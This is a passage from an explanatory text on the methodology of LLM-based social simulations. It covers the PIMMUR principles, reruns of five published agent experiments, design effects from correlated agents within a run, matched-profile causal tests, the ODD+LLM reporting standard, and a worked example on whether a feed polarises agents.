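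The third objection is that these tests require too many runs. Testing one alternative in each of the thirteen categories, one at a time, with 30 runs per version and four models, takes $14 \times 30 \times 4 = 1{,}680$ runs. That is feasible, but it misses cases in which two changes affect the result only when combined. Testing every combination would take $2^{13} \times 30 \times 4$ runs, or almost a million. Ye and colleagues recommend starting with the choices most likely to produce the claimed result on their own, and stating which ones remain untested.

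### The PIMMUR principles

TRAILS tests whether changing the design changes the result. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) sets out six conditions that a design should meet before anyone treats its result as evidence about human society. The September 2026 version applies them to 576 studies from 350 papers.

- **Profile:** agents should differ in background, values or ways of thinking, because copies of one model with no personas may agree simply because they are copies. Of the studies that gave enough information to judge, 85 per cent complied.
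- **Interaction:** agents should respond to what other agents have actually done. A prompt that says "ten others chose A" describes a crowd that doesn't exist. This was the principle that studies met most often, at 93 per cent.
- **Memory:** agents should keep what they learn and update it over time. An agent that rewords a rumour, passes it on and retains nothing can't come to believe it. The rate was 84 per cent.
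- **Minimal control:** the instructions shouldn't push agents towards the expected result, as Chuang and colleagues did when they wrote confirmation bias into the prompt. Only 47 per cent complied.
- **Unawareness:** the model shouldn't be able to work out which experiment it is in, since it may then produce the textbook result. This can happen even with neutral instructions, because some experiments are famous. The rate was 38 per cent.
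- **Realism:** a claim that agents resemble people needs a comparison with human data, not only with a mathematical model of society. The rate was 36 per cent.

Only 14 of the studies met all six principles, and the other 91 per cent broke at least one. The principles don't apply to research that studies AI agents for their own sake. They also allow researchers to give agents a trait in order to study its effect. For example, a study of how selfish people share a resource may make its agents selfish.

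The figures for minimal control and unawareness are less certain than they look. Six LLMs judged whether each prompt steered the agents, and a study failed if at least three judged that it did. GPT-5.6 approved 28 per cent of the studies and Gemini 3.7 approved 73 per cent, so the result depends heavily on which models are used as judges. For unawareness, the same models had to identify the experiment from its instructions. They succeeded 65 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for earlier models on a smaller set of papers. But Bin Tareaf's naming games showed that a model that can identify an experiment doesn't necessarily behave differently as a result.

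### Five experiments run again

The PIMMUR team also repeated five published experiments and corrected the faults they had found.

In a simulation of fake news, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias. On average, 56 per cent of agents believed the news with that instruction and 33 per cent without it. The difference persisted when the team reworded the prompts.

In a version of the telephone game, 15 agents passed a message along a chain with instructions to be as accurate as possible. Without that instruction, the message changed faster, at a rate not significantly different from when agents were told to be as inaccurate as possible.

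The third experiment concerned herding. In the original version, agents changed their answers when the prompt stated how many others had chosen each option. The odds of a change were about 1.5 times as high as when agents had to learn the others' views in a discussion. However, a discussion conveys the majority view less clearly than a count does, so the agents in the discussion may have been less aware of the majority rather than less willing to follow it.

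The fourth was about social balance, the theory that people avoid being friends with two people who are enemies of each other. The share of balanced groups of three fell from 61 to 34 per cent when agents had to infer relationships from conversation instead of reading them in the prompt. The original result was weak evidence of a preference for balance, because tossing a coin for each pair would give 62.5 per cent. If feelings are mutual, three people can be friends or enemies in eight patterns, and the experiment counts five of them as balanced. The new result suggests a different tendency, since agents often noticed that two of their friends were enemies and stayed friends with both.

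The fifth result, that a few agents in a growing network end up with far more friends than the rest, held both when newcomers could see how many friends everyone had and when they had to choose friends by talking to other agents. The two distributions of friend counts had statistically indistinguishable shapes.

These reruns show that one sentence or one piece of information can produce a large part of a published result. They don't show how often this happens, because the team chose experiments that broke at least one of two principles, minimal control and unawareness. *The PIMMUR Principles* also describes the original findings as often vanishing or reversing, but this overstates the change in the fake news experiment, where a third of agents still believed the story.

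### Why a hundred agents are not a hundred observations

Even in a well-designed simulation, counting each agent as a separate observation can overstate the evidence, because agents in the same run read one another's words. If one agent makes a memorable argument in the second round, the others may repeat it and shift their answers together. The results from a run with 100 agents would then mainly reflect one chance remark, which might not occur in another run.

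*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) tested how interaction changes copies of one model. Each run had eight copies of a Qwen3 model, which differed only in a private document about how to divide a budget. In some runs, the agents discussed the budget in pairs for 30 rounds, while in others they had the same documents but no discussion. All the agents took a ten-question personality test at the beginning and end.

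Agents that had discussed a budget changed their answers on the personality test more than agents that had not, although the test had nothing to do with budgets. The measure of change adds up the shifts in five traits. With a budget for community grants, the total averaged 1.68 after discussion and 0.76 without. With a budget for retraining workers, the averages were 1.63 and 0.71. Both differences were statistically significant, but each was only about 0.18 points per trait on a five-point scale.

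In a further set of runs, agents wrote just as much text without a partner, and their answers shifted by 1.45 and 1.43. Writing alone thus accounts for about three quarters of the extra change, and the further effect of conversation wasn't statistically significant.

A larger change doesn't by itself show that agents depend on one another either, since agents working alone can all change and still be independent. The relevant measure is the intraclass correlation, $\rho$, which is above 0 when agents in the same run resemble each other more than agents in different runs. In Zheng and colleagues' main experiments it ranged from −0.08 to 0.13. With $k$ agents per run, treating them as independent overstates the sample size by a factor called the design effect:

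$$D = 1 + (k-1)\rho$$

With eight agents per run and the highest correlation, this is about 1.9, so 80 agents across ten runs would provide about as much information as 42 independent agents.

The problem grows with the size of the run. Suppose a study has five runs of 20 agents, $\rho$ is 0.2, and the agents' support for closing the high street to cars rises by an average of 4 points, with a standard deviation of 10.

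| | Agents counted as independent | Allowing for shared runs |
|---|---|---|
| Design effect | 1 | $1 + 19 \times 0.2 = 4.8$ |
| Effective sample size | 100 | $100/4.8 \approx 21$ |
| Standard error | $10/\sqrt{100} = 1.0$ | $10/\sqrt{20.8} \approx 2.2$ |
| 95% interval for the rise | 2.0 to 6.0 | −0.3 to 8.3 |

The rise looks clear in the first column but could be zero in the second. The correct interval is even wider, about −2 to 10, because five runs are too few to estimate the variation between runs precisely.

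Adding agents to the same five runs would barely help, because even with a million agents in each, the effective sample size would stay below $5/0.2 = 25$. Splitting the same 100 agents into 20 runs of five agents each would raise it to about 56, if $\rho$ stayed the same. A single run, like the one in Smallville, gives no information about how much the result varies between runs, however many agents it contains.

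Zheng and colleagues recommend calculating one figure per run, basing the error bars on the variation between runs, and comparing each run with a matched one in which the agents don't interact. They criticise OASIS for calculating intervals from posts and comments within a single simulation.

### Testing a proposed cause

Repeated runs can show that a result is reliable, but not what caused it. To identify the cause, researchers can use the matched comparisons of Liu and colleagues, in which two runs differ by only one sentence in every agent's profile.

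Liu and colleagues' simulation of residential segregation shows why an outcome must be able to change before a simulation can test what causes it. The simulation has 32 homes and runs for 20 rounds, each representing half a year. When households could take as many actions as they liked, they chatted and did chores but rarely moved, so no proposed cause of moving could have had much effect. The researchers therefore limited each household to one main action per round. They made this choice before testing any explanation, so they couldn't have chosen it to favour one.

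They then compared eight sentences in twelve combinations of model and wording. Without any of them, 5.8 per cent of white households and 3.4 per cent of Black households left in each round, a gap of 2.4 points. A dislike of living among neighbours who are mostly from another group widened the gap by 3.6 points. A dislike of living beside any family unlike one's own widened it by 4.3, but less consistently. To compare such effects, Liu and colleagues use

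$$\text{control power} = \frac{\text{average effect}}{\text{standard deviation of the effect across combinations}}.$$

This was 1.30 for the first sentence and 1.09 for the second.

Households unsurprisingly leave when their profiles describe them as disliking their neighbours, so the experiment is more useful for comparing explanations and checking how each one works. According to one sentence, getting to know new neighbours makes the family think better of them. A well-known theory holds that contact of this kind reduces prejudice, so the sentence should have narrowed the gap. It had no clear effect, apparently because households directed only 34 per cent of their logged actions towards neighbours, compared with 43 per cent without the sentence. The extra contact never took place, so the simulation didn't test the theory.

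In a separate simulation of group discussion, some sentences led to more discussion but not to more extreme opinions, so the number of messages was not a reliable sign of polarisation.

In a public-goods game with 268 combinations, some ways of saying that an agent dislikes inequality raised contributions and others lowered them. Moving the same sentence elsewhere in the profile could also change its effect. More runs of a single wording would have made the estimate more precise but would not have revealed either problem.

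### What a report should contain

Other researchers can't repeat these checks unless they know exactly what the original software did. Downes and colleagues propose ODD+LLM, an extension of ODD, the usual standard for describing agent-based models. It adds five blocks:

- **Architecture:** what the agents remember, how the software retrieves it, what they can do, and how they communicate.
- **Identity:** where the personas come from, their exact text, and whether they change.
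- **Model settings:** the exact version of every model, including those used for scoring, along with the date of access and settings such as temperature.
- **Behaviour:** how the software builds each prompt, including the fixed text, the order of its parts and how much history it contains, and how it turns the reply into an action.
- **Validation:** the number of runs, the unit behind the error bars, the comparisons with people and with simpler methods, and any tests of wording or format.

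The behaviour block also covers how the software handles replies it can't read. In Ye and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, an agent that gives an unreadable answer twice counts as defecting. If one format produced more unreadable answers than another, agents using it would look less cooperative, so a report should give the rate of unreadable answers.

To show how much a missed detail can matter, Downes and colleagues rebuilt the naming game of Flint Ashery and colleagues using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a choice of two letters. The original prompt tells the model to act as an outside observer and predict what a player will choose. With this prompt, 7 of 20 runs settled on M, and the agents took about 16 rounds to agree. When the prompt addressed the model as a player instead, every run settled on M, in about 5 rounds. The original paper states the observer's role, but someone rebuilding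 the game could easily overlook it.

Six other changes, such as listing the oldest rounds first, gave between 30 and 55 per cent. With only 20 runs each, these results can't be told apart from one another or from a coin toss, so smaller effects could have gone unnoticed.

Downes and colleagues then checked 28 published simulations and found that none fully described its main call to the language model. On average, a paper left open 25 choices that could affect the simulation. The papers were incomplete on 77 per cent of the items about building prompts and handling replies, though the exact percentage is uncertain because only one person did the coding. The standard lets other people check whether a simulation is accurate or robust, but following it doesn't make a simulation either of these.

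### An example: did the feed polarise the agents?

Suppose a researcher runs 100 agents once on a simulated social network whose feed shows each agent posts it already agrees with. The standard deviation of the agents' opinions on closing the high street, measured on a scale from 0 to 100, rises from 20 points to 30. The researcher concludes that the feed polarised the agents. The table applies the checks in turn, with invented results. The personas are neutral from the second check on.

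| Check | Result | What the researcher can still claim |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same agents with posts in order of time | The spread reaches 26 without the agreeing feed | The feed added 4 of the 10 points |
| Remove "you distrust the other side" from the personas | 24 with the feed, 22 without | The feed adds 2 points |
| Run 20 matched pairs and compare pairs, not agents | Average difference 2.0, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 3.4 | The effect is unlikely to be chance |
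| Write the personas as prose, bullets and a table | Differences of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 | The format doesn't explain it |
| Check when opinions start to diverge | After agents read their first feed | The timing fits influence by the feed |
| Use networks with and without separate camps | 2 points with camps, none without | It happens only where camps already exist |
| Repeat with three other models | About 2 points in one, none in two | It happens in two of the four models |

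The original claim fails because most of the increase came from the personas and would have happened without the agreeing feed. The results support only a narrower conclusion, that in two of the four models, when like-minded agents are already connected, a feed of agreeing posts widens the spread of opinions by about 2 points more than a chronological feed does. In Ye and colleagues' terms, the dependence on these connected camps limits the scope of the claim. The dependence on the model is more serious for a claim about people, because nobody knows which of the four models, if any, responds to a feed as people do. To find out, the researcher would have to give real users the two feeds and measure their opinions.
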